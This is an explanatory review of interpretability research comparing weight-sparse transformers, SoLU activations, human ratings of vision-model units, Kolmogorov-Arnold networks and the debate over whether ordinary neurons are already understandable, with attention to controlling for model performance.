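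Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes, not individual edges. If ten neurons in a dense circuit each read from 20 channels, the circuit has 200 edges, even if most of those weights hardly matter. A sparse circuit with the same nodes could have far fewer. Gao and colleagues say removing edges directly would be better, and doing so might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

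They also call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, so they examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. But the team chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

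With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. This trade-off serves as a baseline trend, so a new design has an advantage only if its circuits are smaller than the trade-off predicts for its loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both loss and circuit size.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. At equal compute, a dense model would therefore be much more capable. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the capability of leading models. They also tried training a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one. In two early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model had the expected effect on the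 dense model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. One of its dense controls, Pythia-70m, was trained on general text instead of code, so comparing it with the coding model does not isolate the effect of sparsity. The study also includes a more closely matched pair, a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of simple stories.

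### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret without losing any performance. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

The team replaced the transformer's usual activation function with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

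SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. Large values suppress small ones, so the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron stays almost the same, but one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

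SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalization step, which rescales the neurons' outputs. They then trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size.

To compare interpretability, members of the team looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model.

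| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is much too large to be due to chance. For the 64-layer models, the difference of 9 points has a standard error of about 9 points, so there may be no gain at that size. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU does not account for all of the gain.

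Elhage and colleagues also doubted the gain in interpretability. Layer normalization divides the outputs by their standard deviation, so it can enlarge a feature that SoLU has just shrunk for being spread across many neurons. The network could then keep using superposition through weak activations, which the raters did not see. One team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded.

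The team later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The control for performance was good, but SoLU may have moved the features that were hard to understand into weak activations, which the measure did not cover.

### Nine vision models rated by people

Larger and more accurate models could also be easier to interpret, since they have more units to divide their features among. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

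Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then picked which of two new images activated the unit more. The examples were photographs in one version and synthetic images optimized to activate the unit in the other. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relationship with these scores, so controlling for it would change little. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest model.

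With synthetic images, interpretability scores tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, so a raw comparison would favor less accurate models. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the ordinary one with these images, but adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so this result does not show an advantage at equal performance.

The main test used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, people's success dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell nearly to chance. The study therefore shows that scale did not make units' strongest responses easier to predict. It provides less evidence about how the nine models compare over the rest of their activity, a gap that also concerned the SoLU team.

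### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection has one weight and each neuron applies a fixed function. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead learns a curve for every connection. Its inventors promoted it in 2024 as more interpretable, because a person can plot the curves and sometimes recognize a formula in them.

To compare KANs and MLPs fairly, researchers have to choose what to hold equal, because a KAN uses more parameters per connection and more arithmetic per parameter. *KAN or MLP* (2024) explains how to count both, including the arithmetic needed to evaluate the curves. *PowerMLP* (2024) calculates that KANs with commonly used settings need more than 20 arithmetic operations per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for an MLP.

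*A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compares a KAN with an MLP on 784-pixel images. The KAN has two layers of connections and about 914,000 parameters, and the team enlarged the MLP until it had almost exactly as many. The KAN still needed 52.9 million operations and the MLP only 1.63 million, a 32-fold difference. The KAN has nine parameters per connection, so its parameters describe about 102,000 curves, which is far too many for a person to read even if each one is clear.

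An accuracy advantage can be hard to interpret when the models differ in both parameter count and training time. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which used 12 tabular datasets, KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The KANs took more than 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the MLPs rarely took more than five.

*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but also much larger. The team therefore tested smaller MLPs with about as many parameters as the KAN, and limited the claim of an MLP advantage to cases where only performance matters.

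These comparisons measure accuracy and compute, so they do not test whether KANs are more interpretable than MLPs. A direct test would train a KAN and an MLP to equal accuracy on the same task, then ask people to predict each network's output on new inputs from its curves or weights. Small networks that learn a known formula would suit KANs best, but results from them might not apply to image or language models.

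### Are ordinary neurons already understandable?

Researchers developed weight sparsity and SoLU because they believed ordinary neurons are hard to understand. Nick Cammarata disputed this belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons.

Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and treat the positive and negative halves of a neuron's activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The shares depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one function.

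If the 90% figure is right, a new architecture could raise the share of understandable neurons by 10 points at most. SoLU's gain of 25 points started from a baseline of 35%. But the two baselines are not directly comparable, because the SoLU raters spent only a minute or two on each neuron and rated neurons from different models. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The tools, the models and the definition have changed since then, so the increase does not show that newer models are easier to understand.

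Cammarata also reports a more controlled comparison using InceptionV1, the same network as GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with newer architectural features and the same model size and training data. The new features were meant to help deep layers learn better, so the gain probably did not come from lower performance. Cammarata also found that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly understandable.

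Other work from 2026 supports parts of the argument:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. These are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into simpler features.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This allows a neuron to have different meanings at different times.
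- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling it from text on a similar subject would be harder.

Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Simulating neurons' strong activations from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off.

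Reactions outside Goodfire were mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's estimate could hold even if a high share of neurons were readable, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how millions of them work together. For the same reason, Cammarata's figure would shrink the advantage claimed for SoLU more than the one Gao and colleagues measured, which concerns the connections between nodes.

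### When the measure depends on performance

Some interpretability measures change with a model's performance even when its internal structure remains equally clear. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in their 64-layer models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people cannot recognize in two minutes. If so, a time limit would lower the better model's interpretability score.

Circuit size has a similar problem. A model that is bad at a task may need many extra nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, or may never reach it. Its large circuit would reflect low ability as well as tangled structure. Matching models on pretraining loss only partly solves this problem. Models with equal average loss can still differ in particular skills, so it would help to check each full model's loss on every task.

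Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the loss increase to 2.9%. The table shows the smallest and largest models of four families.

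| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Larger models therefore look more interpretable when measured by the share of neurons needed, but less interpretable when measured by the number. The number seems more relevant to someone who wants to trace everything that contributes to one prediction, because each extra neuron adds work.

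The 2.9% limit also allows a smaller absolute rise in loss for better models. Loss can rise by 0.087 for a model that starts at 3.0, but by only 0.058 for one that starts at 2.0. This stricter limit could account for some of the extra neurons the better model needs. inneratom-ai could test this by repeating the measurement with the same absolute rise in loss for every model, and by comparing models from different families that start with equal loss on the same text.
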